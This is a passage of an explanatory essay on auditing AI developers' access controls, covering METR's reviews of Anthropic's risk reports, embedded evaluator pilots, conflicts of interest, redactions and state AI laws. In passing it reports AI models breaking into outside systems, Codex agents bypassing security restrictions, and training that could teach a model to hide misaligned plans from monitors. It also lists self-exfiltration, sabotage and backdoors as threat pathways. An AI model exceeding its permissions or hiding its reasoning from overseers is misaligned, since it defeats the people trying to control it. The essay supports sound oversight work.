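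The omission is understandable because METR adapted the checklist from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which studied a model. But the pilot's argument depended on Anthropic's safeguards, so a checklist for such a report should cover them too. One item could be "We have listed every account that can change the training dataset, and we tested the list on the date given."

To check the answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview only one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

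One interview is a weak check. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer is wrong, interviewing one at random has a 10 percent chance of finding such a person, while interviewing 20 has about an 88 percent chance. For permissions, there may be no employee who knows the answer is wrong. If none of the 400 researchers in the directory example knew how the settings combined, METR could have interviewed them all and found complete agreement.

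### The answer that changed

In one of its follow-up questions, METR asked Anthropic about pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure could teach a model to leave misaligned plans out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

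The first answer was probably sincere. Anthropic's staff were describing their own training process, presumably with much better records than METR had, but they looked more closely only after a second question. An answer such as "only the data team can write to this dataset" could be wrong for the same reason, so a reviewer should ask whether it comes from memory or from a recent export.

A configuration error can also make a sincere answer wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate disclosure by Anthropic that, because of a technical error, rewards in 8 percent of training episodes had depended partly on the model's private reasoning. Such an error, like an overlooked permission, may not stop anything from working.

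Follow-up questions can make answers worse as well as better. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to METR, five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Reviewers should therefore ask for the original answers as well as the final ones. For permissions, they can also compare both sets of answers with an export of the permissions, which pressure on staff would not change.

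### What the 2026 reviews established about security

When reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked more than two dozen questions and again received the unredacted text and a draft from the Alignment Stress-Testing team. In its accounts of both reviews, METR mentions the internal drafts but does not describe their conclusions about security.

METR found Anthropic's reasoning and evidence sufficient for four of the pathways most closely tied to access: targeted sabotage, code backdoors, self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment. It had reservations about data poisoning and two other pathways because it doubted Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. Its main criticism of access controls was the minor point, later removed, about Claude having more ways to gain privileges than any one employee.

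METR's review doesn't describe any test of who could reach the weights or change a dataset. Its agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's conclusions about these pathways follow from the company's description of its controls, but weaker evidence that the description is accurate. METR recommended that people try to defeat Anthropic's code review, its monitoring of Claude Code and its screening of training environments. It also recommended a broad analysis of how Anthropic uses AI internally and what opportunities for sabotage this creates, which would require much of the inventory described earlier.

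In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's willingness to reject arguments it finds weak makes its agreement elsewhere more credible, but it can't make up for tests that nobody ran. METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but at the time nobody knew that an early version had broken into outside systems in January.

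The timing of a review affects what readers learn from it. METR reviewed a version of the Opus 4.6 report from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March, and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second review. METR recommends reading the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Someone who reads only the second learns less about how many problems the company missed on its own.

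### What embedded evaluators could examine

In March 2026, METR also spent three weeks directly testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. It found several vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the major claims of the Opus 4.6 report. Charnock and colleagues, a team from the research organisation GovAI and elsewhere, want such work to become routine through embedded assessments. In these assessments, independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices.

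Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects: monitoring of internal agents, model alignment, and agents' security controls and permissions. For security controls, evaluators would check which agents run in sandboxes, whether the reasons for leaving others out are good, and whether staff follow the company's policy. They would also test whether isolation still holds if an agent takes over a supporting service, as happened with OpenAI's package service.

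For permissions, evaluators would check whether agents can get tools, credentials, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. They would examine the settings, the records of what agents can actually reach, and the rules that allow or block each action. They would also review how staff request and approve more access. That review could have caught the hurried grant of write access to Ana's file, if someone had recorded the grant.

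The proposal starts from agents rather than assets. An evaluator who looked only at the settings of Ana's agent might never open the shared directory, so records of what agents can reach are the most important item on the list. Charnock and colleagues leave the protection of model weights for later assessments.

They wrote in September that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of security controls and permissions. The closest example became public in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Besides flaws in monitoring, the researchers found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions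 and act with their users' full permissions.

Outside evaluators found this difference between nominal and effective permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in which the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers of the summary can't tell which of OpenAI's safety claims had relied on the restriction.

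### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since begun larger arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced four pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give further details of the pilots.

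| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risk | Lowest tier; needs approval to publish |
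| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they speak to and can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
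| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | "Deep access", mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

None of the six reviews has permissions as its stated subject. METR's work at Anthropic is the most likely to cover them, because METR has access similar to that of an internal risk assessor, who would need to know about access controls. METR's assessment of monitoring at OpenAI may involve the same questions, though it isn't designed to answer them.

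OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots fall short of that promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, made a similar criticism. The right to select interviewees would be a serious weakness in a permissions audit, since the engineer who knows about a forgotten account may not be on anybody's list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one protection. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn where the evaluators didn't look, although this disclosure can't uncover a fault.

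Evaluators are also new principals, so the inventory should include them. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them company-managed devices, logging their activity and limiting their access to what the review needs. They point out that European Central Bank inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems and work in a lockable room. Read-only access would let evaluators export settings but not run the marker-file tests described earlier, which require an account to attempt a change.

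### The dispute over commercial ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

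On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic agrees that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but defends paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work.

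Nonprofits face this criticism too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Few people have the necessary expertise, so Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical. They prefer disclosure of conflicts and a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they assessed or a competitor.

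A commercial tie matters less for some parts of a permissions audit than for others. A second evaluator can repeat a test of whether an account can change a marker file. Choosing which accounts to test and deciding whether a fault is serious take more judgment, which gives an evaluator more room to favour a client. A developer that relies on a commercial partner could therefore have an evaluator with no commercial tie to it choose the tests and rate the faults.

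### How much of an inventory to publish

Publishing an inventory would let outsiders compare a developer's claims with its listed settings. Other developers could learn from any faults it revealed, and the company would be under pressure to fix them. But outsiders can't log in to check that the inventory is accurate or complete, so the public would learn less from it than it might seem.

Publishing a full inventory of accounts and groups would do more harm than good. It would show attackers which accounts are worth stealing and which exceptions are still open, and it could end up in a future model's training data. Publishing totals, test dates and the age of open exceptions would be much safer, especially if the developer repairs a fault before describing it.

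Even an unpublished inventory carries some legal risk. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to record faults in its systems. That would harm safety because engineers can't reliably repair faults that nobody has recorded. An evaluation agreement can reduce the problem by setting out in advance how both sides will respond to legal demands.

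A reasonable compromise is to redact the public version and have an outsider who has read the full text confirm that the redactions are reasonable. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report, METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced its interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It also persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about differences between its models.

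The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, including text on two-party control that Anthropic withheld for public safety. METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be a more accurate label for that redaction. It agreed that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR's agreement supports withholding the text on two-party control, but it doesn't confirm that the control works. An attestation about permissions should cover both whether the redaction is justified and whether the control works.

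For the invented directory, an evaluator could write: "On 21 April we confirmed that only two people could approve changes to the nightly scripts. The developer removed their names and the name of the system. These redactions don't affect our conclusion. We did not test the backup system." This would show readers what the evaluator tested and when, while revealing little to an attacker.

Such a statement is useful only if the developer can't suppress an unfavourable one. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's Opus 4.6 review altogether, though it didn't. Under the October arrangement it can't veto METR's findings, and CNA reports that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

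### What the law requires

Two voluntary instruments and three state laws are relevant to these questions. The voluntary instruments are the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Instrument | Main duties on security or audit | How close it comes to file permissions |
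|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Protect unreleased weights; have qualified independent evaluators test models | Covers the people and programs that can access the weights |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that includes security for unreleased weights; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | The developer chooses how much detail to give |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Similar to SB 53 |
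| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a framework; hire a third party each year to audit compliance | Depends largely on what the framework promises |
| White House accord | Work with independent external auditors or evaluators | No published detail at this level |

The EU Code comes closest. Its signatories commit to explicitly authorising the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and to auditing that access at least every six months. They also commit to keeping a register of where the weights are stored and checking training data for signs of tampering, although they may use other measures that achieve the same security goals. An auditor could use the commitment on access to demand a list of accounts. But the job account in the directory example couldn't read the weights, so a company could fully meet that commitment while 400 people could alter its training data.

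SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It also covers the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. As Charnock and colleagues explain, developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but a summary can easily omit permissions. The law lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that the redactions are justified.

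The accord is broader but has less force. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it had committed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Any sensible reading of that phrase includes permissions, but the pilots OpenAI chose concern alignment, monitoring and training.

Illinois has the strongest audit duty of the five, because a third party has to check compliance every year. If a developer promises in its framework that only approved accounts can change training data, the auditor has a reason to ask for the permissions export, but the auditor may accept a written policy if the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards". Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break. Regulators could reduce that incentive by requiring every framework to state who can change training data and when someone last tested those permissions.
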